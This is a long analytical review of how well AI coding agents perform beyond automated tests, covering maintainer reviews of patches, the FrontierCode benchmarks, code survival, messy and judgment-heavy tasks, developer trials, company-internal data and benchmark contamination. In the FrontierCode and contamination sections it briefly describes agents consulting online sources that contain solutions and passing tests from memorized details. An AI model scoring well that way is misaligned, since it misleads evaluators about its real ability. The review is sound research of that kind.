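Most of the results so far come from automated graders, which check whether code behaves correctly. Maintainers reviewing a pull request also consider whether the code fits the project, includes tests and documentation, and can be worked on by other people later. Agents do much worse by this standard. When maintainers reviewed patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, they would have merged only about half, even after an adjustment for how often they reject good human work. It is much less certain whether agents are also improving more slowly by this standard.

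### A first comparison on 18 issues

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares test results with code review on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library, and three from Hypothesis, a testing tool for Python. The original human changes averaged more than 500 lines. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each issue without seeing the human author's tests, and passed all of those tests in 38% of runs (95% interval ±19 points). METR's staff reviewed one randomly chosen run for each of 15 of the 18 issues and found none that a maintainer could merge as written.

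They looked for five kinds of problem:

| Problem | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems | 64% | 50% |

In every row but the first, patches that passed had about as many problems as those that failed. One passing patch added a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji in two. The function behaved exactly like the human version, but the patch did not use a helper function the library already had, checked inputs unnecessarily, and lacked adequate tests and documentation.

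The reviewers estimated that this patch needed another 15 minutes of work and that the four passing patches needed 26 minutes on average. The maintainers had spent an average of 1.3 hours per issue, so a patch that was not ready to merge could still save most of an hour, minus the time to review it. These estimates are very rough, and the reviewers were not the projects' own maintainers.

Four passing patches is also a very small sample. If half of all passing patches were fit to merge, four rejections in a row would happen 6% of the time. METR adds that both projects have unusually strict standards, that it chose issues with many tests, and that a better scaffold or more specific instructions might have fixed many of the problems.

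The 38% pass rate helps estimate how much longer newcomers take than maintainers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a horizon of about one hour, so METR's success curve gives it a 44% chance on a task of 1.3 hours. If newcomers needed 12.4 times as long as maintainers, as on METR's internal issues, the predicted pass rate would be only 8%. If they needed a fixed 80 minutes more, it would be 30%, which is much closer to the observed 38%. Good public documentation may explain why the gap is smaller here than on METR's internal issues.

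### Four maintainers and 296 patches

In March 2026 METR published a larger study in which four maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified. They said whether they would merge each patch or request changes. The patches came from five models, the oldest from June 2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. METR did not tell the reviewers whether a person or a model had written a patch, although they could sometimes have guessed from the style.

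The main analysis counts every patch that failed the tests as a rejection. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches covering 27 issues. They found a valid patch for only one of those issues.

The reviewers also judged 47 golden patches, which these projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers differ over style and over which changes they ask for, so some rejections of AI patches must also reflect the reviewer rather than the code. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. A merge rate of 34% becomes an adjusted score of 50%, and a model that matched the golden patches would get 100%. Test scores need no adjustment because every golden patch passes the tests.

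Merge rates averaged 34.9 percentage points below test scores before adjustment (standard error 2.2) and 24.2 points below after it (standard error 2.7). These figures imply that about 58% of patches passed the tests, and that the share maintainers would have merged was 23% before adjustment and 33% after it.

Dividing by 0.68 assumes that reviewers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they accept a fraction f of bad patches, and q is the true share of good ones, the raw merge rate is

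0.68q + f(1 − q)

With a raw rate of 34% and f at 10%, q is 41% rather than 50%, so the adjustment may overstate the models' performance. The 68% is also uncertain because it rests on 47 patches, and METR's standard errors don't include that uncertainty. A conventional 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 30 points.

The result also holds under a more lenient pass mark. METR asked reviewers how close each patch was to being mergeable and counted anything above 80% as a pass. About 85% of golden patches passed, but the models' adjusted scores were still only about half their test scores.

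### Why maintainers rejected them

Reviewers gave one of three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it did not properly solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Some patches therefore failed at what the tests were supposed to check.

The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its test-passing patches functionally wrong. Claude Opus 4 had almost the same merge rate as 3.7 Sonnet, but it had still improved, because many patches that would previously have failed the tests now had only quality problems. Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

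Quality problems are often easy to fix, but the agents had no chance to fix them. A human contributor usually gets comments and submits a revised version, and the golden patches were the final versions. So METR does not claim that the models were unable to write mergeable code. Its result is about first attempts, made without instructions tailored to each project.

The review also differed from ordinary practice in ways that could help or hurt the agents. Maintainers had no continuous integration, the automatic checks that normally run on every pull request, because the code was too old for the current tools. They knew that the patches had passed tests, and METR told them not to object if a patch included no tests of its own, which excluded one of the most common faults in the August comparison. The changes were small, with golden patches averaging about 17 lines. Larger changes offer more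 chances to break a convention, so the gap could be wider on longer tasks.

METR also converted both standards into time horizons:

| Model | Test-passing patches reviewed | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
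| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Sonnet 4.5's horizon is about six times shorter by the maintainers' standard. If that factor stayed constant, it would delay a forecast by 18 months at the long-run doubling time of 207 days, or nine and a half months at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

However, the factor depends on OpenAI's time annotations, which are probably too short for the easiest issues. If these issues take 15 minutes instead of 3.9, eight minutes on the old scale corresponds to about 19 on the new one, and the factor falls from six to 2.6. The gap in merge rates is the sounder result because it does not depend on estimates of human time.

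### Whether merge rates are rising more slowly

If the gap between test scores and merge rates is widening, test scores overstate the pace of progress. In METR's data, adjusted merge rates rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the 95% interval just includes zero.

The estimate also changes with the choice of models and projects:

| Data | How much more slowly merge rates rose | Standard error |
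|---|---|---|
| All five models | 9.6 points a year | 5.5 |
| Only models that set a record when released | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| Sphinx | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| scikit-learn | −12.1 (merge rates rose faster) | 10.0 |

The second row leaves out only GPT-5. The result is weak evidence of a slower trend because it changes this much when one model is removed and reverses in one of three projects. METR also describes it as weak evidence. METR's attempt to compare doubling times was even less conclusive, with a 95% interval spanning more than 13 years.

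Even if the difference of 9.6 points is real, it would not mean that tests were becoming a worse guide. The adjusted and unadjusted trends together imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and adjusted merge rates by about 18. If maintainers had always accepted 58% of passing patches, the average for the whole period, merge rates would have risen by 16 points a year, slightly less than they did. The gap in points grew because more patches passed the tests, while the share of passing patches that maintainers would merge held roughly steady.

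Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* uses the same data to reach the far more pessimistic conclusion that language models had not become better at programming for over a year. The post compares three descriptions of the merge rates: a rising line, a single step up in late 2024, and no change. It leaves out each model in turn, fits each description to the other four, and predicts the missing model's merge rate. No change had the lowest average squared error, at 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for the step and 0.0129 for the line.

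Five models are too few to support that conclusion. After taking square roots, the typical error is about 11 percentage points for the line and 10 for no change, a small difference. Chance alone moves each model's raw merge rate by four or five points, since each tried only 95 issues. Leaving out Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the oldest model by eight months, also puts the line at a disadvantage, because it must then extrapolate a long way from four closely spaced points. No change also fits better than the step, so the same test would imply that there was no improvement in late 2024 either.

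The post is right that the data do not establish steady growth in merge rates during 2025, but the data do not rule it out either. In a postscript, the author says that newer models may have brought another jump and that nobody had measured their merge rates as carefully.

### Benchmarks built on maintainers' criteria

Having maintainers read every patch is slow and expensive. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark for which maintainers write down their standards in advance. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, developed it. Maintainers of 36 open-source repositories helped build 150 tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. For each task, they listed blockers (faults that would stop them from merging a patch) and lesser criteria such as readability. A patch with any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria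 it meets.

Tests check the patch's behavior, and a language model judges qualities such as style. Some other checks limit how much code the agent may change. Others run the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail, because a test that passes before the bug is fixed doesn't detect the bug.

One task is to add a function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for only the first line of a long warning and sent the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the right text, but if someone later changes where warnings go, part of the message will end up in the wrong place. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero.

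In June 2026 Opus 4.8 had the best scores, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These imply a score of about 87% on the easiest 50. The overall score depends so much on the choice of tasks that it cannot be used to estimate how often maintainers merge agents' work.

Version 1.1 also gives zero to runs that made unfair use of the internet, such as consulting a source that contains the solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks from more repositories, with 43% more blockers. Current models score lower on it:

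| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The models are much further apart on the new version. Extra blockers would widen the gap even if the tasks were no harder, because a patch that misses any one of them fails. Suppose one model meets each blocker 95% of the time and another 90%, independently. Going from seven blockers to ten cuts the first model's pass rate from 70% to 60%, and the second's from 48% to 35%.

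Given these scores, newer models probably still have trouble meeting maintainers' standards. But the scores do not extend METR's trend, because the tasks are different and much harder, and no maintainer reads the individual patches. The standard may also be stricter than real review. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because Cognition's audits found flaws in the originals. METR's reviewers also rejected about a third of the golden patches.

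Snorkel AI (2026) reports a "tasteful solve rate" for its own benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench. In July, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied at 34.7%, or 33 tasks each. All three models solved 13 of the tasks, and 55 tasks were solved by at least one model. A team that ran all three and could recognize the best patch would therefore get acceptable work on 55 tasks, compared with 33 from any one model.

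### What happens in real repositories

Maintainers of public projects now decide on agents' pull requests every day, and these requests can go through revision like any other. Their decisions depend heavily on the project. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines agent-written fixes for performance problems and finds that a project's past merge rate for agents' requests made more difference than any measured property of the fixes. Projects that had merged at most 40% of agents' requests accepted 33% of these fixes, those that had merged more than 90% accepted 84%, and those in between accepted 57%.

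Acceptance also rose with a project's experience of the particular agent, from 37% where the project had never seen it to 70% where the project had already merged at least 20 of its requests. Trust may grow with experience, or some projects may have easier work or better instructions for agents. In either case, merge rates on public sites could rise because projects are more welcoming to agents, without any improvement in the code. The overall rate across the three groups, about 60%, is also not comparable with METR's adjusted 33%, because people choose which jobs to give an agent and which results to submit.

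Researchers disagree about how well agents' code lasts after it is merged. Popescu and colleagues found that lines written by people survive longer than those written by any of the agents they studied. Xia and Miller found that agents' lines are changed or deleted at about the same rate as people's, but more often to fix defects. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested how much such conclusions depend on the method. They followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 repositories and analyzed them in 88 ways.

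The main measure is the hazard ratio, which compares how likely agents' and people's surviving lines are to be modified at any given moment. A ratio below 1 means agents' lines last longer. Within the same repositories, and with each pull request counted once, the ratio was 0.76 for agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot. Different methods changed the size of this advantage but generally not its direction.

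For Devin, which works more autonomously, the result depended on the method. When Rahman and colleagues compared code across repositories and treated every line as independent, Devin's lines were modified sooner than people's in 15 of 22 analyses. But one commit can change thousands of lines at once, so lines in the same repository are not independent. When the researchers accounted for this, only three of the 22 analyses showed the difference, no more than with randomly shuffled labels. They found no difference when they compared code within repositories.

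Seemingly minor choices in the analysis had large effects on the results. About a third of the human lines were in folders of third-party or generated code, which projects replace all at once. Including those folders raised the share of human lines modified from 30% to 50%, while the agents' share stayed at 23%. In the team's earlier study, a search for the keyword "auth", meant to find security work, also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their commits. This made agents' code appear to need far more preventive maintenance than it did.

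The evidence suggests that agents' merged code is not generally disposable, but survival is weak evidence of quality. A line may survive because it is good or because nobody uses it, and maintainers had already rejected the worst patches. All of the pull requests date from before August 2025, so the agents behind them are more than a year old, a limitation shared with METR's reviews. People made most of the later modifications to agents' code under every counting method.

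## Messier tasks and work inside real organisations

The patches that maintainers reviewed all answered a written issue with a known fix. Much paid work has neither, because the goal is vague or nobody knows what a good answer looks like. METR has tested how such messiness affects agents in its own suite and, in 2026, on tasks that call for judgment. OpenAI and Google have published data on the work their staff hand to agents. Agents do worse on all this work than on tidy benchmark tasks, and their time horizons on company work seem to be at least ten times shorter. It is much less clear whether they are also improving more slowly.

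### Scoring tasks for messiness

Kwa and colleagues listed 16 yes-or-no factors that make a task more like messy real work, and gave each HCAST and RE-Bench task one point for every factor that applied. The factors include whether the task depends on a limited resource, whether the environment changes while the agent works, and whether the situation is novel. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, a blog post about the paper, also mentions irreversible mistakes and the agent being unable to tell whether its actions caused a result.

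The tasks scored 3.2 for messiness on average, and none scored above 8. Among tasks of equal length, each extra point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. A model that passes half of the tasks of a given length would therefore pass about a third of those that score two points higher.

Kwa and colleagues also read 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and 32 by o1. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of GPT-4's failures but only two of o1's, while giving up too early accounted for eight of GPT-4's and 16 of o1's. The newer model was better at adapting to its mistakes, but agents still struggled where they got no clear feedback or had to seek out relevant information.

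Kwa and colleagues compared the trend on the messier half of the tasks with the trend on the tidier half. Models did worse on the messier half, but their success rate there rose about as much over time, with no sign of a plateau. An equal rise from a lower starting point can mean faster growth in the time horizon, because on METR's usual curve, going from 10% to 40% takes three doublings of the horizon, while going from 40% to 70% takes two.

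This is reassuring only for tasks about as messy as those in the suite. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, higher than any task METR tested. A rough extrapolation, which is not Kwa and colleagues' own, shows how much that could matter. On a curve with a steepness of 0.6 per doubling, a drop from 50% to 42% has the same effect as making the task 1.45 times as long. If every further factor had that effect, messy tasks would compare with an average task in the suite as follows:

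| Messiness score | Equivalent increase in task length | Delay at 207 days per doubling | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 times | 21 months | 11 months |
| 12 | 27 times | 32 months | 17 months |
| 15 | 81 times | 43 months | 23 months |

Nobody has checked whether the effect stays constant beyond a score of 8. The 8-point figure is also hard to interpret, because METR chose the factors partly for seeming to give models trouble, so some correlation with failure was to be expected. A program scored every task in both halves, so the comparison leaves out tasks that a program can't score, which are one of the most important kinds of messy work.

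### The objection from checkable problems

*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, makes two objections that are more fundamental than messiness. The first is that time is a poor measure of difficulty, because problems can be difficult in ways that have no common unit. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard as Shannon's.

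The second objection concerns what the post calls benchmarkable problems, which have precise solutions that can be checked automatically. To write such a test, someone must already know what would count as a solution, and often what would count as progress towards one, so these problems tend to be closer to existing knowledge than open problems are. They are also the easiest problems for developers to train models on. If so, benchmarks overstate what models can do, and the post's author doubts that progress on simple tasks helps much in predicting when transformative abilities will arrive.

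One of METR's authors replied in the comments that the paper had tested external validity in several ways, including the messiness scores and the internal pull requests. The critic agreed to correct an earlier description of these checks as mostly about whether an agent could find solutions by brute force, but still considered them too narrow for a benchmark that people use to predict world-changing abilities. Another commenter pointed out that messiness had affected the models' success at any given time but not the trend. A third answered that METR's tasks are not very messy.

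The first objection weakens the forecasts only a little. Its author accepts that a measure can predict well without corresponding to anything fundamental, as some intelligence tests do, and a horizon restricted to software tasks does not require ranking Shannon against Amundsen. The second objection is harder to answer because every check in the 2025 paper used fairly well-specified software work. Answering it requires tasks whose results only a person can judge.

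### Tasks that call for judgment

METR's November 2026 update, which introduced the longer TH2 suite, included messier tasks. Newsroom America, summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored and considered useless in every case. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

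According to METR, recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, or with Faisal's summary, in which no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. Perhaps a design can clear the bar without being good enough for METR's staff to use.

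In the same year, the longest measured horizon rose from about five hours to about a work week. Nobody can tell from verbal grades whether judgment improved at a similar pace, because the number of doublings between "clearly below" and "borderline above" is unknown. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, found a similar split. It concludes that agents inside AI companies complete projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress is easy to verify. For example, in MirrorCode, a benchmark METR built with Epoch AI, agents must recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. Current agents can do this for programs that would take a person weeks, and the original program in effect serves as an answer key. Agents were significantly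 weaker where they needed strategic judgment or had to anticipate an adversary. METR based this finding partly on eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to work out how to mimic sunlight.

METR (2026) also tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June. Among 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But on a separate open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. Automatically scored tasks leave much less room for either mistake, because their authors have already chosen the measure of success. For its evaluation of Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) used a test of conceptual reasoning and Sunlight, a task in which the agent does open-ended research and writes a report.

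The evidence for a gap in performance level is therefore fairly consistent, although it comes from a handful of tasks and one organization's judges. It provides almost no information about how fast agents are improving.

### Developers timed with and without AI

Researchers can also look beyond benchmarks by measuring whether people finish real work sooner with AI. In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced contributors to large open-source projects, who worked on 246 real tasks from those projects. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

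*METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, a summary of METR's work, reports that the developers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them about 20%. People can therefore be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

The slowdown is compatible with the horizon of about an hour that METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The developers were insiders, who are much faster than the contractors whose completion times METR used to measure task length, and they had to check and repair the AI's code to meet their projects' standards. The trial also measured people working with AI, whereas a horizon describes an agent working alone.

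METR then started a larger trial. By its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), the trial had about 40 developers and 300 completed tasks. In February 2026 Becker and colleagues estimated that developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a 95% interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

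Becker and colleagues do not trust these estimates because of which developers and tasks were included in the trial. Some developers declined to take part, or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up, because they did not want to risk having to work without AI, as METR explains in its February 2026 progress report. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If all the tasks would take equally long without AI, the true saving is 25%. But if the developer submits only the tasks that AI does not speed up, the trial will show no saving.

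Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on a single task hard to define. If a developer supervises three agents on three tasks for two hours, each task takes two hours, but the developer has worked only two hours in total.

Because of both problems, the estimates for late 2025 probably understate the true benefit. The 19% slowdown is still good evidence about the tools of early 2025, but it should not be used as evidence about current agents. The two trials have different kinds of bias, so comparing them cannot give a growth rate.

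### What agents complete inside AI companies

OpenAI has tried to measure agents on its own research. In September 2026, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* announced that the company had an automated "research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gave more detail about the tasks that researchers hand to agents, measuring each task's length by the time a person would need for it. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents complete 46% of the delegated tasks that would take people two to four hours. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI also found its models weaker on tasks assigned by employees than on the easier and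 more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite.

The average combines very different success rates for different kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex programming for inference, the process of running a trained model. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work and shifted from 80% checks to 80% inference programming, the overall success rate would fall from 68% to 36% without any change in the model.

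Google's data in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety and security report for that model, show no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Some parts of the work are becoming automated, but humans remain involved.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with forecasts based on benchmarks. In one comparison, a benchmark-based estimate of 26.7 hours is 133 times the 80% horizon implied by OpenAI's data and 177 times the one implied by Google's. The implied horizons are therefore about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

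The 50% horizon can also be roughly estimated from OpenAI's figures, at about 2.2 hours. This estimate uses a logistic curve that passes through 80% at 12 minutes and 46% at 2.8 hours (the geometric mean of two and four hours). The same curve gives a 20% chance of success on a task of 24 working hours. OpenAI's claim about tasks of a few days can therefore be true even though agents fail most of them.

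### Testing Naam's comparison

Naam's main claim is that the 80% horizon estimated from benchmarks is 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. Naam concludes that forecasts built on METR's trend greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing.

The longer horizons in this comparison were estimated from models' scores on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, rather than measured by METR. An error in converting ECI scores to METR horizons could inflate the gap. METR's own figure for the best models in November 2026, about a work week at 50% success, provides a check. In the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If that still holds, a 40-hour horizon at 50% corresponds to 6.7 to 10 hours at 80%.

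The table compares these estimates with OpenAI's data. The second row assumes that Naam used the same 12 minutes for both ratios, and the last two rows are rough calculations from METR's reported result:

| Benchmark figure | Benchmark horizon | OpenAI's horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI estimate for the best models on September 1, at 80% | 26.7 hours | 12 minutes | 133 |
| ECI estimate for the same model that OpenAI used, at 80% | 6.6 hours | 12 minutes | 33 |
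| METR's work week, converted to 80% | 6.7–10 hours | 12 minutes | 33–50 |
| METR's work week, at 50% | 40 hours | 2.2 hours | About 18 |

The 133-fold gap looks like an artifact, because a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success would imply a horizon of more than 100 hours at 50%, well above what METR reported over two months later. The 33-fold gap remains when METR's result replaces the index. But that gap is only about half as large at 50% success, which means much of it depends on the choice of 80%.

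One reason may be that some delegated tasks are impossible, an objection to which Naam responds in an addendum. A researcher may ask an agent to make an idea work that cannot work, or forget to give it access to the data. METR removes faulty tasks from its suite when it finds them, but nobody can remove them from real work in advance. Even a small share of impossible tasks has a large effect on the 80% horizon, because it uses up most of the 20% of failures allowed. With a steepness of 0.6 per doubling, the effects are:

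| Share of impossible tasks | 80% horizon | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 times shorter | 1.3 times shorter |
| 15% | 5 times shorter | 1.5 times shorter |
| 19% | 32 times shorter | 1.7 times shorter |
| 20% | None, however good the model | 1.8 times shorter |

OpenAI's two figures fit METR's usual steepness if about 13% of the tasks are impossible. The 50% horizon on the remaining tasks would then be about 3.2 hours, and METR's figure would be 12 or 13 times as long at either success rate. This calculation does not show that 13% are impossible. Some failures might instead come from researchers' vague instructions or agents' careless mistakes on short tasks, and those failures count against the agents.

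METR's task lengths also reflect how long capable newcomers take, while OpenAI's are for its own kind of work, presumably as its researchers would do it. On METR's internal issues, contractors took about 12 times as long as maintainers, and a difference that large would account for the whole remaining gap. But those issues took maintainers only minutes, and the insiders' advantage may shrink on longer tasks. If newcomers instead need a fixed 80 minutes more than insiders, a task that takes insiders 3.2 hours takes newcomers 4.5 hours, and a roughly ninefold gap remains.

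Estimating how long a person would have taken to do an agent's task adds further uncertainty. METR's researchers were within a factor of four for about 80% of the tasks they estimated, and people who know a job well may forget how long its dull parts take. But random errors partly cancel out, so the estimates could explain a large gap only if they were too short on average.

Success may also mean something different, because a researcher can reject work that would pass a test. Maintainers rejected many such patches, which made Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon about six times shorter. The selection of tasks could raise the success rate if researchers delegate what they expect agents to do well, or lower it if they use agents for tedious and poorly specified jobs.

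Together, these differences could explain the 33-fold gap, but the gap still matters because impossible requests, unstated context and demanding reviewers are ordinary features of work. Naam is therefore right that a company should not expect an agent with a 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks to succeed on half of the company's own 40-hour projects. However, the data do not show that METR mismeasured its tasks, and the ratio of 33 should not be used as a general conversion factor.

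The claim about growth has weaker support. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark-based forecasts imply. But four months is barely longer than one doubling time at the current rate, and OpenAI reported in its September post that agents were handling increasingly complex tasks. If researchers respond to better models by delegating harder work, success rates understate the improvement. Sorting tasks by length corrects for this only partly, because tasks of the same length can also become messier. On the assumptions above, if the share of impossible tasks rose from 13% to 15%, the 80% horizon would fall by a third, enough to hide more than half a doubling.

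A fairer test would give successive models the same sample of past company tasks and time people on some of them. It would compare the models' 50% horizons rather than their 80% horizons, and reviewers would grade the results without knowing which model produced them.

### Faster research at Anthropic

A finding from the same month seems to contradict Naam's conclusion that real progress is much slower than forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and staff interviews. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it concluded that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times). METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the speed-up.

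Outsiders can examine only part of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public evidence relies heavily on AECI, Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, on which METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence of the cause. The estimate also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz concedes that, with public models alone, one could argue that progress was steady apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos.

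AECI consists of benchmark scores, so a faster rise in it raises the same question of external validity as METR's trend. If Anthropic's models improved mainly at checkable tasks, the index would speed up more than their performance on the work Naam describes. Readers cannot check for this using the public evidence, though the redacted evidence may address it.

Research could still speed up a lot even if agents can only handle short tasks at work. If agents took over half of researchers' work, and supervising them took no time, researchers could get twice as much done. That half could consist entirely of short, easily checked tasks, so no agent would need to complete a long project alone. Progress might still not double, because experiments also need computing power. Google found no significant acceleration, which shows that partial automation does not always speed up the whole process.

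## How task sets are kept free of contamination

A benchmark score measures ability only if the agent has to work out the solutions for itself. SWE-bench Verified and many similar benchmarks take their tasks from public code, and the solutions have been online for years. Models remember some of these solutions, and one experiment suggests that this familiarity inflates their time horizons by a factor of 1.4 to 2. Benchmark makers have several ways of keeping solutions from models, but the resulting task sets are often small or contain many faulty tasks. None of these methods prevents developers from training models on tasks of the same kind.

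### How solutions leak

Contamination usually happens in training, because developers train models on public code, including the repositories that benchmarks draw on and their issues, fixes and release notes. A model trained on a fix may reproduce all of it, or only details such as which file to change or what the maintainers called a new function. Either can help the model pass tasks that would otherwise be too hard.

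An agent may also find the solution during the test, even when the task is newer than the model. Its copy of the repository may include later commits (saved changes) that contain the fix, or it may find the merged pull request online if it has internet access. Scores may then rise simply because agents get better at searching.

Training a model on tasks similar to those in a benchmark does not show it the benchmark's solutions. A model trained on thousands of bugs in Python projects does get better at fixing such bugs, but a benchmark made up of those bugs overstates the model's progress at other work.

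A small calculation shows how memory affects a time horizon. Suppose a model always solves a share m of the tasks from memory, whatever their length, and solves the rest with the probability p from METR's usual curve. Its success rate is then:

m + (1 − m)p

The measured 50% horizon is roughly the task length at which this equals one half. With a steepness of 0.6 per doubling, memory has these effects:

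| Share of tasks solved from memory | Measured 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times too long |
| 20% | 1.8 times too long |
| 30% | 2.9 times too long |
| 40% | 6.4 times too long |

Memorizing a given share of the tasks lengthens the measured horizon by the same factor for weak and strong models. If every model has memorized 20% of the tasks, all horizons are 1.8 times too long, but the doubling time is still correct. If the share rises from zero to 30% over two years while the true horizon doubles four times, memorization adds 1.5 doublings, and the measured doubling time is 4.3 months instead of six. A rising share is plausible because people discuss a popular benchmark's tasks and republish them in datasets. If developers got better at filtering their training data, the share would fall and the measured trend would be too slow.

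### What models remember of SWE-bench Verified

By February 2026 OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped create. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the issue did not mention. One task was to make pylint, a Python code checker, read type hints, but the tests import a function named get_annotation, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests covered behavior beyond what the issue described. One task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests come from a pull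 request that fixed three.

The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, well above Brand and Denain's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. They also make memorization unusually valuable, because a model that has memorized the name get_annotation can pass where a better programmer would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these require a parameter, edit_only, that the issue doesn't specify. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. Those 31 tasks are 6% of the benchmark, and the best score had risen by the same 6 percentage points in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%).

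OpenAI also had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 turns, trying to draw out details they could only know from training. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not given the answers away. All three models under test reproduced a fix or the wording of a task. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini recited the description and the exact change. These examples show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores.

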